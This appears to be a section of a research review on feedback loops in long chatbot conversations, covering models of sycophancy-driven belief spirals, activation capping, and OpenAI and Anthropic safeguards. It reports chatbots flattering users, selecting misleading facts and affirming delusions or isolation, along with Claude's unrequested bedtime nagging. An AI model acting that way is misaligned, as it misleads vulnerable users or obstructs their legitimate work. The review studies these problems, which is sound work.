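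2. The chatbot privately draws a few facts that bear on the question. Most favour the truth, but some are misleading.
3. With probability π, the chatbot gives whatever reply will most increase the user's belief in the opinion they just stated. Otherwise it reports one of the facts at random.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot always reports a fact at random.

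*Catastrophic spiraling* occurs when the user's belief in the false claim comes within a small, fixed distance of certainty at any point in the conversation. In simulations, this happens more often with any positive π than with an impartial chatbot. In Konigsberg's simulations, about 45% of trusting users became deluded at a high π.

A small example shows why. Suppose each fact has a 60% chance of favouring the truth, and would have a 40% chance if the other claim were true. A reply that favours the truth then multiplies the user's odds on the truth by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a reply against it divides them by 1.5. An impartial reply favours the truth 60% of the time. A pleasing reply, if the chatbot may invent facts, favours whatever the user just said. If the user's belief in the truth is p, then

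chance that a reply favours the truth = πp + 0.6(1 − π)

The user's log odds rise on average when this chance is above one half and fall when it is below. The balance point is p = 0.6 − 0.1/π. With π = 0.5 it is 0.4, so a user whose belief in the truth falls below 40% will tend to lose more of it. The balance point is unstable. A belief on either side tends to keep moving away from it without settling, because each agreeable reply adds the same amount to the log odds as the last. If π is below 1/6, there is no balance point and the average movement is always towards the truth, but it is weaker than with an impartial chatbot, so some users still spiral after a run of misleading replies.

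### How true statements can mislead

Chandra and colleagues tested a chatbot that could choose which facts to report but couldn't make them up. Fewer users spiraled than with a chatbot that could invent facts, but the rate still rose with π and was clearly above the baseline at π = 0.1.

Suppose the chatbot in the example can choose between two facts in each round. The chance that at least one of them is misleading is 1 − 0.6² = 64%, so it can usually find a true statement that supports a false belief. The table shows the share of initially undecided users who would at some point become 99% sure of the false claim if the conversation went on indefinitely. These are exact results for the example, not the figures from the simulations.

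| π | Chatbot may invent facts | Chatbot may only select facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.2 | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

Even an impartial chatbot misleads a few users, because true evidence sometimes points the wrong way by chance. Giving the selective chatbot more facts makes it more dangerous. With ten facts per round, it can find a misleading one 99.4% of the time, which leaves it almost as free to mislead as a chatbot that lies. A web search that returns hundreds of accurate pages gives a sycophantic chatbot many facts to select from.

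### Why a warning helps only partly

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how sycophantic it is. This user initially treats every value of π as equally likely, then learns about π and the disputed claim at the same time. Far fewer of these users spiraled. When the chatbot could invent facts, the rate of spiraling was significantly above the baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5, and it declined from 0.6 upwards.

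The decline at high π comes from how these users detect flattery. An undecided user states one opinion in one round and the opposite in the next, and can tell that a chatbot that agrees with both is flattering them. At a lower π, the chatbot sometimes disagrees, so it seems worth listening to. Once the user leans strongly one way, they state the same opinion nearly every time, and constant agreement could mean either that the chatbot is flattering them or that they are right.

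With both safeguards in place, an informed user and a chatbot limited to true statements, the spiraling rate is significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2 upwards. Selected facts misled informed users more than invented ones did, probably because selection leaves fewer statistical traces. The rate rises with π, and the threshold of 0.2 is where the difference became large enough to detect with the number of simulations that Chandra and colleagues ran. More simulations might have detected it at a lower π, so values below 0.2 are not necessarily safe.

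Konigsberg added a second conversation, in which the user talks to a friend who believes what they say. In 120,465 simulated trials, informed users were almost never deluded, but their effect on the friend was 85 to 95% as large as that of uninformed users. Konigsberg concludes that informed users pass on a bias that sounds moderate, so the friend has no reason to question it.

The conclusion is less alarming given how the effect is measured, which is as the average absolute difference between the friend's final belief and the belief the friend would have held if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. An informed user who distrusts a sycophantic chatbot learns little from it and stays undecided, so the friend learns little too. The measure does not distinguish this failure to learn the truth from being misled. Counting the friends who came to favour the false claim would separate the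 two.

### More certain, but no more often right

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Batista and Griffiths, contains a related proof. Their chatbot generates an example as if the user's stated hypothesis were true, rather than looking for the most persuasive reply, and the user treats the example as independent evidence. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief across users does not change, while each user becomes increasingly certain. If there are two hypotheses and everyone starts with a 10% belief in the true one, about 10% of users become certain of it, and the other 90% or so become certain of the false one.

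A survey that reported only average beliefs would find no effect. The results of an experiment with 557 people were consistent with the proof. When the chatbot offered random examples, 29.5% of participants found the hidden rule, compared with 5.9% when GPT-5.1 behaved as usual. Only 14.1% found it when the chatbot offered examples chosen to contradict their guess, so the problem isn't simply a lack of disagreement.

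In both models, the modeller sets the level of sycophancy by hand. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) instead derives it from the user's behaviour. If users check surprising answers more often than expected ones, a chatbot can best avoid exposure by moving its answers towards what the user already believes. Checking every answer at the same rate doesn't produce this effect, although the chatbot still gains by exaggerating. Gallacher's model, which Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) describe in *Teacher Knows It Best*, varies the level of sycophancy with the user's satisfaction, which makes spirals develop faster. A fixed π may therefore understate the feedback in a long relationship with one chatbot.

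### Drift with a restoring force

Dongre and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that drift levels off by itself. They model the chatbot but not the user. D(t) is the gap at turn t between the tested model's next-word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, measured as the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. In their model, the gap changes because of a systematic tendency, bounded random noise, and corrections such as reminders of the task. If the systematic tendency shrinks large gaps, D settles near a resting level D*.

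The experiments used two kinds of task. In one, a model rewrote a passage over eight turns as exactly three formal bullet points, while the user asked for changes such as a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. Reminders came at turns 3 and 6. In the other, the tested model played a customer with a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard or booking a flight, with reminders at turns 4 and 7. In the customer task, reminders lowered the average gap by 6 to 12% and raised a judge model's ratings of how well the customer kept to its profile and goal by 16 to 27%.

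To estimate the resting level, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change at each turn:

D(t+1) − D(t) = c + s·D(t)

The change is zero at D* = −c/s. For LLaMA-3.1-8B without reminders, the paper reports c = 29.2 and s = −1.43, so D* is 20.4. With reminders, D* fell to 17.6. In the same table, D* for LLaMA-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, although the paper describes a consistent downward shift.

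A short calculation shows why the negative slope doesn't establish a restoring force. Let X be the value at one turn and Y the value at the next, with the same variance and no connection between them. The slope of Y − X against X is

covariance of (Y − X) and X ÷ variance of X = (0 − variance of X) ÷ variance of X = −1

The correlation between the change and the starting value is −1/√2 (about −0.71), and the line accounts for half of the variation (R² = 0.5). Medical researchers have argued about this problem for years, because patients with the worst starting scores seem to recover the most. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* gives the same two values for random data, and *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* points out that such a correlation should be compared with −0.71 rather than 0.

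Without reminders, the fits for GPT-4.1 and LLaMA-3.1-70B each have a slope close to −1 and an R² of 0.494, which match the values for random numbers. A slope of −1 is compatible with a bounded gap, but it would mean that one turn has no effect on the next, so there would be no feedback loop to restrain.

Each estimate also seems to rest on only seven data points. Eight turns give seven changes, and all six rank correlations in the paper are multiples of 1/28, as they would be for seven points. If so, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the LLaMA-3.1-70B slope runs from about −2.3 to 0.2. The slopes stayed negative when Dongre and colleagues resampled the conversations, but slopes from random numbers would usually stay negative too. In a series this short, even a random walk, which has no resting level, tends to give a negative slope.

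Measurement error makes the slope even more negative, according to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, and there are signs of it in Dongre and colleagues' results. GPT-4.1 is the reference model, so its gap from itself should be zero. They report a gap below 0.05 in one place, but their fit puts the gap's resting level at 1.8.

Longer conversations would allow an estimate of the carry-over that avoids both problems. If a gap returns to one level with carry-over *a*, the correlation between values two turns apart is *a* times the correlation between neighbouring values. Random measurement error weakens both correlations by the same factor, so their ratio is still *a*. For instance, correlations of 0.4 between neighbouring values and 0.2 between values two turns apart would imply an *a* of 0.5. Unrelated numbers would give two correlations near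 zero.

### A bound that becomes negative

Dongre and colleagues also offer a formula for how far the gap can be from its resting level:

|D(t) − D*| ≤ λᵗ·|D(0) − D*| + (ε − δ)/(1 − λ)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that corresponds to the carry-over, ε is the largest possible noise, and δ is the average strength of the reminders. They apply the inequality to strong reminders, where δ is larger than ε, but it can't hold there. For example, if λ = 0.5, ε = 1, δ = 2 and the starting distance is 4, the right-hand side is 0 after one turn and −1 after two, but the left-hand side is a distance and can't be negative.

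A reminder lowers the gap's resting level rather than bringing the gap closer to the old one. With a constant correction δ at every turn, the resting level falls from D* to D* − δ/(1 − λ), as long as that isn't below zero, and noise can keep the gap up to ε/(1 − λ) away from it. In the one-line equation, such a reminder lowers *b* and leaves *a* unchanged, so it reduces drift that was already bounded but wouldn't stop a runaway process.

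*AMEL* (2026) provides better evidence for a bounded level. Models judged test items after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgments, 90% of which had gone the same way. The earlier judgments biased the new one, but the bias was about as large after 5 as after 50. This doesn't fit the simplest Bayesian account, in which every further example adds evidence, and suggests that the models responded more to the proportion of each verdict than to the number. But the experimenter fixed that proportion. In a real conversation, a biased reply would raise the majority verdict's share, which could make the next reply more biased.

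*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) takes the opposite position, that drift can slow down but never reverse unless someone clears the context, because a correction leaves the earlier text in place. The earlier text does continue to influence the model, but later text can outweigh it. In Dongre and colleagues' example, LLaMA-3.1-8B exceeded its word limit on turns 2 and 3 and was back within it after a reminder on turn 4, even though the long versions were still in its context.

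### When one resting belief splits into two

A third kind of model has one resting level under some conditions and two under others. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti describe a user's belief by its log odds H, where 0 means undecided, positive values favour a delusion and negative values favour reality. The belief changes at the rate

dH/dt = gH + r₁(1 + e^(−H)) − r₂(1 + e^H)

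The gain g is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's fondness for flattery. Without a chatbot, r₁ is the rate at which the person slips into the delusion and r₂ the rate at which they come out of it. When both rates equal r, the equation becomes

dH/dt = gH − 2r·sinh(H)

For small H, sinh(H) is close to H, so the belief changes at a rate of about (g − 2r)H. If g is less than 2r, any leaning fades and the user returns to being undecided. If g is more than 2r, being undecided is unstable and the slightest leaning grows. The growth eventually stops because the sinh(H) term rises exponentially and overtakes gH. Physicists call this *symmetry breaking* because the equation is symmetric between the two claims, but each user ends up favoring one.

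With r = 0.5, the threshold is g = 1. At g = 1.2, belief in the delusion settles at either 26% or 74%, and at g = 2 it settles at either 10% or 90%. If the person leans towards reality, with r₁ = 0.4 and r₂ = 0.6, a delusional resting level appears only when g reaches about 1.68, and it appears suddenly, at a belief of about 72%. A small change in the chatbot could therefore have no visible effect on most people and a large effect on a few.

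Opposing evidence can free a trapped user if it is strong enough. With r = 0.5 and g = 1.2, a steady push of 0.08 towards reality on this scale removes the delusional level. At g = 2, the push must be 0.90, about eleven times as strong. A weaker push lowers the belief only while it lasts, but after a stronger push ends, the belief stays near reality.

Ghosh and colleagues also find that selected facts are harder to deal with than invented ones. If a chatbot picks its sources to suit the user, the evidence follows H, which amounts to a larger g. Their informed user is barely fond of flattery, so the ordinary gain is close to zero, but selected evidence can still add gain. In the Bayesian model, by contrast, users who know about sycophancy can also fall for invented facts.

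Ghosh and colleagues chose the values of r₁, r₂ and g without using data, and the pull that stops the belief from growing is also an untested assumption about people. Under that assumption, a person who is nearly certain would lose confidence very quickly without the chatbot, which seems least plausible for the firmly held delusions the model is supposed to explain.

Ghosh and colleagues later connected many such users in a social network and added a few well-connected "teachers" who learn the truth and pull their neighbours towards it. With a fixed budget, a few teachers who change quickly can work better than many who change slowly. But in the equations, the teachers move towards the truth at a constant speed forever, and their pull grows with their distance from everyone else. Their eventual success is therefore guaranteed, and the model is useful only for studying how long it takes.

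### Tipping between competing basins

*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) models the language model's output but not the user's beliefs. It represents the text so far (C), desirable answers (B) and undesirable answers (D) as vectors. In the paper's tests, B and D are each the average of a model's late-layer activations over six sample phrases. A *dot product* multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds up the results. A larger dot product of C with B or D makes the model more likely to produce that kind of text next.

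The condition for an immediate switch is therefore C·D > C·B, or equivalently

C·(D − B) > 0

If this is negative, the model starts with desirable text. If B·B > B·D, that text favours more desirable text, and the output stays desirable. If B·D > B·B, each desirable statement makes an undesirable one more likely, and the output tips into undesirable text after a delay.

For example, let C = (0.5, −0.6), B = (1, 0) and D = (1.1, 0.5). Then C·(D − B) is −0.25 and B·(D − B) is +0.10. Attention gives the opening text a weight of e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 and each desirable statement a weight of e^1 ≈ 2.72. After n desirable statements, the balance is

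1.65 × (−0.25) + 2.72 × 0.10 × n ≈ −0.41 + 0.27n

This is negative for one statement and positive for two, so the third statement is undesirable.

The delay depends on the lengths of the vectors. If B and D are equally long, B·D cannot exceed B·B, so delayed tipping is impossible. Language models rescale their activations before each attention step, which removes much of the difference in length. Johnson and Huo find that a rescaled version of their formula usually gives the same direction as the original. In the rescaled version, however, the desirable basin always reinforces itself.

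Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, tested the formula on seven older open models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters. They used three questions that a model could answer falsely or harmfully, such as whether the Earth is flat, and predicted whether such an answer would come at once or after a delay. Their predictions were right in 19 of 21 cases.

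They compare this with the 50% expected from coin flips. Always guessing the more common outcome would be a fairer baseline, and it might also do well, since two of the three questions gave a positive sign every time in their earlier test of six models. The 21 cases are also just three questions repeated across related models. Before making each prediction, they let the model write one word and included it in C, so the formula used a little information about the answer.

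To study long conversations, Johnson and Huo analyzed 207,443 chatbot messages from the logs that Moore and colleagues collected. The odds of an undesirable message were 4.7 times as high when a higher share of earlier messages in the conversation were undesirable, and 2.7 times as high when the user's last message was undesirable. The length of the conversation made no detectable difference. They argue that only their account predicts this ordering of the three effects, and that a persistent topic would make the first two equal.

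But a persistent topic would produce the same order. The share of undesirable messages in a whole conversation indicates its topic much better than a single message does. The analysis also used message labels and no activations, as Johnson and Huo acknowledge, so it shows that undesirable messages cluster but doesn't test the geometry. The clustering is weak, with a correlation of only 0.09 between consecutive chatbot messages. The result for length also conflicts with *DelusionEval*, in which longer histories led to more delusional replies even after adjusting for the content of earlier replies.

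### What would tell the models apart

The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what opposes the feedback.

| Model | One resting level | Two stable levels | Runaway growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational user, pleasing chatbot | Never | Never | Always; towards truth or falsehood if π is high |
| Restoring force | Always, by assumption | Never | Never |
| Symmetry breaking, equal rates | If g is below 2r | If g is above 2r | Never |
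| Competing basins | If only one kind of text favours itself | If both kinds favour themselves | Never, since the text can only switch type |

A user modelled as rational never forgets, so each reply adds to all the earlier ones and the user's certainty has no upper limit. The user in Ghosh and colleagues' model loses confidence faster the more certain they are, which creates a ceiling. Mehta and colleagues' fitted influence model also has a ceiling, because every influence in it fades. None of these models describes the paraphrasing cycles well, and the symmetry-breaking equation can't produce cycles at all, because a single quantity that changes smoothly depending only on its current value can't cycle.

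Pushing a conversation by different amounts would help show whether it has one resting level or two. With one level, it returns after any push, while with two it returns after a small push but stays away after a large one. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) uses the term *lock-in* for drift that persists after a correction, the kind of drift two levels would produce. However, its conversations last only six turns, and a model under constant pressure to drift would also fail to recover if its only resting level were badly placed.

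Two clusters of final beliefs would not by themselves show that each person has two resting levels, because a mix of easily persuaded people and sceptics would form two clusters even if each person had only one. Researchers could remove these differences between people by pairing many copies of one simulated user with the same chatbot, starting the copies at slightly different beliefs, and checking whether their beliefs separate.

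A ceiling is harder to distinguish from runaway growth, because both look flat near the top of a scale from 0 to 100%. The amount of evidence needed to change the user's mind would distinguish them better. In the example with the pleasing chatbot, a user who has heard 30 more replies for a claim than against it needs 30 opposing replies to become undecided again, and one who has heard 300 more needs 300. In the symmetry-breaking model, the belief stops at the same level in both cases, so the same amount of evidence should be enough for either user. An experimenter could have people discuss a harmless false claim with an agreeable chatbot for randomly assigned lengths of time, then count how many counterarguments it takes to make them undecided again.

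The symmetry-breaking model also implies that slower recovery from small disturbances can warn of a nearby threshold. Below the threshold, a small leaning fades at a rate of 2r − g, so recovery slows as g approaches 2r. With r = 0.5, half of a small leaning is gone after 1.4 units of time at g = 0.5, but only after 6.9 units at g = 0.9. If a new version of a chatbot recovers more slowly than the previous one, it may be close to the threshold even if none of its test conversations has spiraled.

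## Correcting drift while a conversation is running

Retraining a model takes months, which is too slow to correct a conversation that is already drifting. During the conversation, a developer can change the model's internal activity, add text to the context, pass the next reply to a different model, or end the exchange. Researchers have tested changing the internal activity of open models. OpenAI and Anthropic have built the other methods into ChatGPT and Claude, mostly without publishing how well they work.

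### A floor on the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues designed *activation capping* to keep a model near its default Assistant character. As the model processes each word, software measures the projection of its activations on the Assistant Axis. If the projection is below a floor, the software raises it to the floor:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h,v⟩ is the projection, and τ is the floor. Suppose the floor is 5. If the projection is 2, then min(2 − 5, 0) is −3, so the formula adds 3v to the activations. Because v has length 1, this raises the projection by 3, to 5. If the projection is 7, then min(7 − 5, 0) is 0 and nothing changes.

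Capping limits how far x can go in the one-line equation without changing *a* or *b*. This stops even a runaway process along this axis, but the model can still change in every other direction.

To choose the floor, Lu and colleagues measured the projections of 912,000 replies, some from the default Assistant and some from models playing other characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th best balanced reducing harmful replies with preserving abilities. That floor is also close to the average for ordinary Assistant replies, so roughly half of them would fall below it and get at least a small push, although Anthropic describes capping as a light touch that leaves most behaviour alone.

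Capping helped only when applied to several layers at once. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

With these settings, harmful replies fell by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that gave the model a harmful persona, such as a violent eco-extremist, and then asked a harmful question. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%. Without intervention, such prompts drew harmful replies 65 to 89% of the time, depending on the model. A 60% cut would leave a rate of about 26 to 35%, compared with less than 5% when the same questions came without a persona.

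Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence held steady under capping, and some settings improved them slightly. But Lu and colleagues chose the settings using these same tests, so scores on new tests could be somewhat lower. They also didn't test fiction or role-play, which capping seems most likely to harm.

### Four replayed conversations

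Each of those 1,100 tests consists of one persona and one question, so the 60% figure is weak evidence about drift over a long conversation. The evidence on long conversations comes from four case studies, in which Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages with capping on from the start.

In the conversation with the insider-trading broker, the capped Qwen still accepted the role, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives. When a user believed Qwen was conscious, it hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour instead of confirming the belief. A third user was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience and decided to stop talking to other people. The uncapped Qwen promised "I will be with you forever", whereas the capped one offered comfort and suggested contact with others. A fourth user, who had grown attached to Llama, wanted to leave the world behind.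 The uncapped model endorsed this, whereas the capped one recognised it as a sign of serious distress.

These results are encouraging, but Lu and colleagues also used the same hand-picked conversations to check their settings. As in *DelusionEval*, the user's messages were fixed, so the replays can't show how the user would have responded to a more careful model. The capped model's context also never contained its own drifted replies. Switching capping on halfway through a conversation would show whether it can reverse drift when the context is already full of such replies.

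The floor also might not work after hundreds of turns, since Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction inside a model can change its meaning during a conversation. Capping requires access to a model's activations, which only the developer has for closed models. Lu and colleagues describe using capping in real products as an open challenge.

### Break prompts and routing in ChatGPT

After reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later.

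Earlier that month, OpenAI had introduced break reminders. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes a pop-up in long sessions with the question "is this a good time for a break?" and a button to keep chatting. OpenAI has published no measurements of its effect. A break might help a person who needs sleep or a talk with a friend, but it leaves the context unchanged, so if they return to the same conversation the next morning, the previous day's endorsements are still part of the model's input.

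In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would pass sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch is temporary and applies to single messages (quoted in Willison, 2025). ChatGPT names the active model only if the user asks. OpenAI had first described the switch as a safeguard for acute distress, but The Decoder reports that Turley's statement extended it to sensitive or emotional topics in general.

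OpenAI hasn't published a separate effect for routing either. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported 65 to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI considers the model over 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations. Those figures are for a retrained model, so they don't measure what routing or break reminders contribute.

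The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026). OpenAI retrained ChatGPT to notice danger that emerges gradually. It also had a separate model write *safety summaries*, short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. In long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests that spanned several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the gains were 39% and 52%, respectively. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries.

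OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the gains are hard to interpret. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The work also covers only self-harm and violence, so it might not help a user whose growing delusion involves neither.

### Reminders and endings in Claude

In long conversations, Anthropic adds a reminder to the end of the user's message to help Claude remember its instructions, according to Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), which contains the January 2026 instructions for that model. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the reminder was still in use in September.

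The reminder's placement makes sense if a model's position depends mostly on the latest message, as Lu and colleagues argue, or if attention to the original instructions fades. But Anthropic has not published a comparison of conversations with and without the reminder. The closest evidence is an experiment by Dongre and colleagues, in which reminders modestly reduced drift in conversations of about eight turns.

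The main system prompt can also correct a model's behavior. The June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model had become worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that Anthropic largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt on its chat website. Developers who use the model through the API write their own system prompts, so they wouldn't automatically get the same correction.

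In August 2025, Anthropic gave two models the ability to end a conversation (Anthropic, *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). The main purpose was to protect the models, in case they have welfare, from persistently abusive users. *Anthropic says some Claude models can now end ‘harmful or abusive’ conversations* reports that Claude may use the ability only as a last resort or at the user's request, and not when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Claude therefore can't use it in some of the most dangerous spirals, but this limit is reasonable because ending the chat could leave a person in crisis alone.

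After Claude ends a conversation, the user can start a new one or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Both remove drifted replies from the context, and users can do either without waiting for Claude to end the conversation. This may be one of the more effective corrections, because Luthra found that a model that had affirmed a delusion in conversation could criticise it in isolation. It would work less well if the chatbot carried over memories from the old conversation.

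The rules for ending conversations have since become harder to check. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) reports that they disappeared from the published prompt in September 2026. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about them, it described similar rules and attributed them to an unpublished part of its instructions. The published prompt also dropped rules meant to discourage dependence, such as one against inviting the user to continue the conversation.

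### What a correction costs

Most long conversations don't need correcting. Suppose 1 in 1,000 is a delusional spiral, and a detector catches 90% of spirals and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would flag 90 spirals and 999 harmless exchanges, so about 11 out of 12 alarms would be false. That error rate is acceptable if an alarm only triggers a pop-up that takes one click to dismiss, but much less so if it makes the chatbot stop playing a novelist's villain or become formal with someone who is grieving.

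Claude's advice to go to bed is a mild example of a false alarm. PCWorld's *Claude keeps nagging users to go to sleep* (2026) describes a user whose chatbot tried to end a late-night coding session. Noqta (2026) reports that other users got this advice at 8:30 in the morning, and that Sam McAllister of Anthropic called the habit "a bit of a character tic". Noqta attributes the habit to the wellbeing instructions and the long-conversation reminder, but this is a guess without a test that removes them.

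Other users complained that Claude's personality changed partway through a conversation. An opinion piece in UX Magazine collects accounts of productive conversations in which Claude turned critical once the reminders began, and of others that became arguments about the reminders. These accounts come from people annoyed enough to write them down, so they can't show how common the problem is. Routing also drew strong reactions, mainly from people attached to GPT-4o.

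An isolated person may rely on the chatbot as their main source of comfort, so a sudden change in its tone could feel like rejection. The change could also lead them to switch to a more agreeable chatbot, or to work around the safeguards as one user in Moore and colleagues' chat logs did. No published trial has measured how often either happens.

Capping has a similar drawback, because the axis measures distance from the Assistant rather than harm. Requests for a particular authorial voice also lower the projection, so a floor that keeps the model from becoming a delusional mystic might also keep it from writing convincingly as a fictional one.

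### Testing whether a model can recover

Most safety tests measure how often a model gives a bad reply. In a long conversation, it matters at least as much what the model does next. Let p be the chance that a bad reply follows a good one, and r the chance that a good reply follows a bad one. If x(t) is the probability that reply t is bad, then

x(t+1) = (1 − p − r)·x(t) + p

If a good reply is followed by a bad one with probability p, and a bad reply by a good one with probability r, the expected share of bad replies follows xₜ₊₁ = (1 − p − r)xₜ + p and settles at p/(p + r). When p is 1%, about 63% of conversations with 100 replies will contain at least one bad reply. With r at 10%, a run of bad replies lasts ten on average, and 9% of all replies are bad in the long run. With r at 90%, a run lasts 1.1 replies on average and the long-run share is 1%. Halving p lowers the long-run share as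 much as doubling r does, but only raising r shortens the bad runs. Shorter runs give a user's belief less time to grow.

Anthropic has tested recovery by *prefilling*, in which a model continues a real conversation with an older Claude model as if the older model's replies were its own. The table shows how often three models responded appropriately in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

| Model | Single message with clear risk | Simulated conversation | Continuing an older model's conversation |
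|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The single messages hardly distinguish the models, while the prefilled conversations separate them by up to 55 percentage points.

The models recovered from sycophancy much less often. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of prefilled conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%, even though all three had scored 70 to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy in simulated conversations. A model that is good at avoiding sycophancy can therefore still have trouble stopping once it has begun. These low rates may exaggerate the problem, because Anthropic didn't select conversations specifically for bad replies, and some probably needed no correction.

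*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview took over conversations where older models had been sycophantic. Both were significantly less sycophantic than the older models. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were clingy, and Sonnet 4.6 had changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 said that the texts weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

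When ChatGPT routes a conversation to a safer model, that model has to continue from replies another model wrote, as it would with prefilling. Anthropic's results suggest that the success of such a switch could depend heavily on which model takes over and whether the problem is a crisis or flattery.

In Luthra's experiment, though, the improvement lasted only a few turns, so a single good reply doesn't show a full recovery. A better test would follow the conversation for perhaps ten more turns and vary the number of bad replies in the context to see whether recovery gets harder as they accumulate. It would also need conversations with nothing to correct, since a model that objects to everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Anthropic attributes Haiku 4.5's better result to training that emphasised pushback, though testers sometimes found the pushback excessive.

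Such a test could also compare ways of recovering. Under the September 2026 prompt, Claude should raise its concerns kindly but not go back over its own earlier behaviour, an instruction missing from the January prompt for Opus 4.5. Not mentioning the earlier behaviour may make the change less jarring. But if Claude has spent 50 messages calling a theory brilliant, the user may need to be told that those messages were wrong. An explicit retraction would also give the model something to stay consistent with in later replies.

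## How training creates or reduces the loop

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Two days later, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI published two accounts of how fairly ordinary training choices had strengthened the model's sycophancy, which long conversations can amplify.

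### How user ratings entered the reward

In the reinforcement learning stage of post-training, the model writes replies to a prompt, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI uses signals for several qualities, including correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that this signal and the update's other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

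The other changes included better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Neither account describes an experiment that adds the changes one at a time, so the user ratings are a plausible but unproven cause.

Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses a number β for how hard training pushes a model towards high-scoring replies. In the usual idealised formula for this kind of training,

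odds of an agreeable reply after training = odds before training × e^(βΔ)

where Δ is how much higher agreeable replies score than other replies. Suppose that 10% of a model's replies are too agreeable and that these score 0.5 higher. Training raises their share to 15% if β is 1, 45% if β is 4, and 94% if β is 10. If another signal penalises empty agreement enough to bring Δ down to zero, the share stays at 10% however hard the training pushes. This may be what OpenAI means by holding sycophancy in check. A new signal that favours agreement would make Δ positive again.

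### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI had no pre-launch test that tracked sycophancy, and its automated tests generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in the reward, so it was unlikely to expose a problem with those ratings.

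An average over all users can also hide severe harm to a few. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test with 100,000 users would include about 70 such people, and their ratings would hardly move the average even if all 70 got worse.

OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, adds that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In the one-line equation, a conversation that starts at 0 reaches level *b* at the first reply, whatever the value of *a*. Someone who scores only first replies therefore can't tell whether a conversation will settle or run away.

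Training prompts can include a long history, so the scorer also sees replies from late in a conversation. But a score for one reply still doesn't account for how that reply affects the user's next message. The user's standards may also have shifted by late in the conversation. A person who has spent 30 turns developing a theory with a chatbot will probably give a thumbs-up to the next reply that endorses it.

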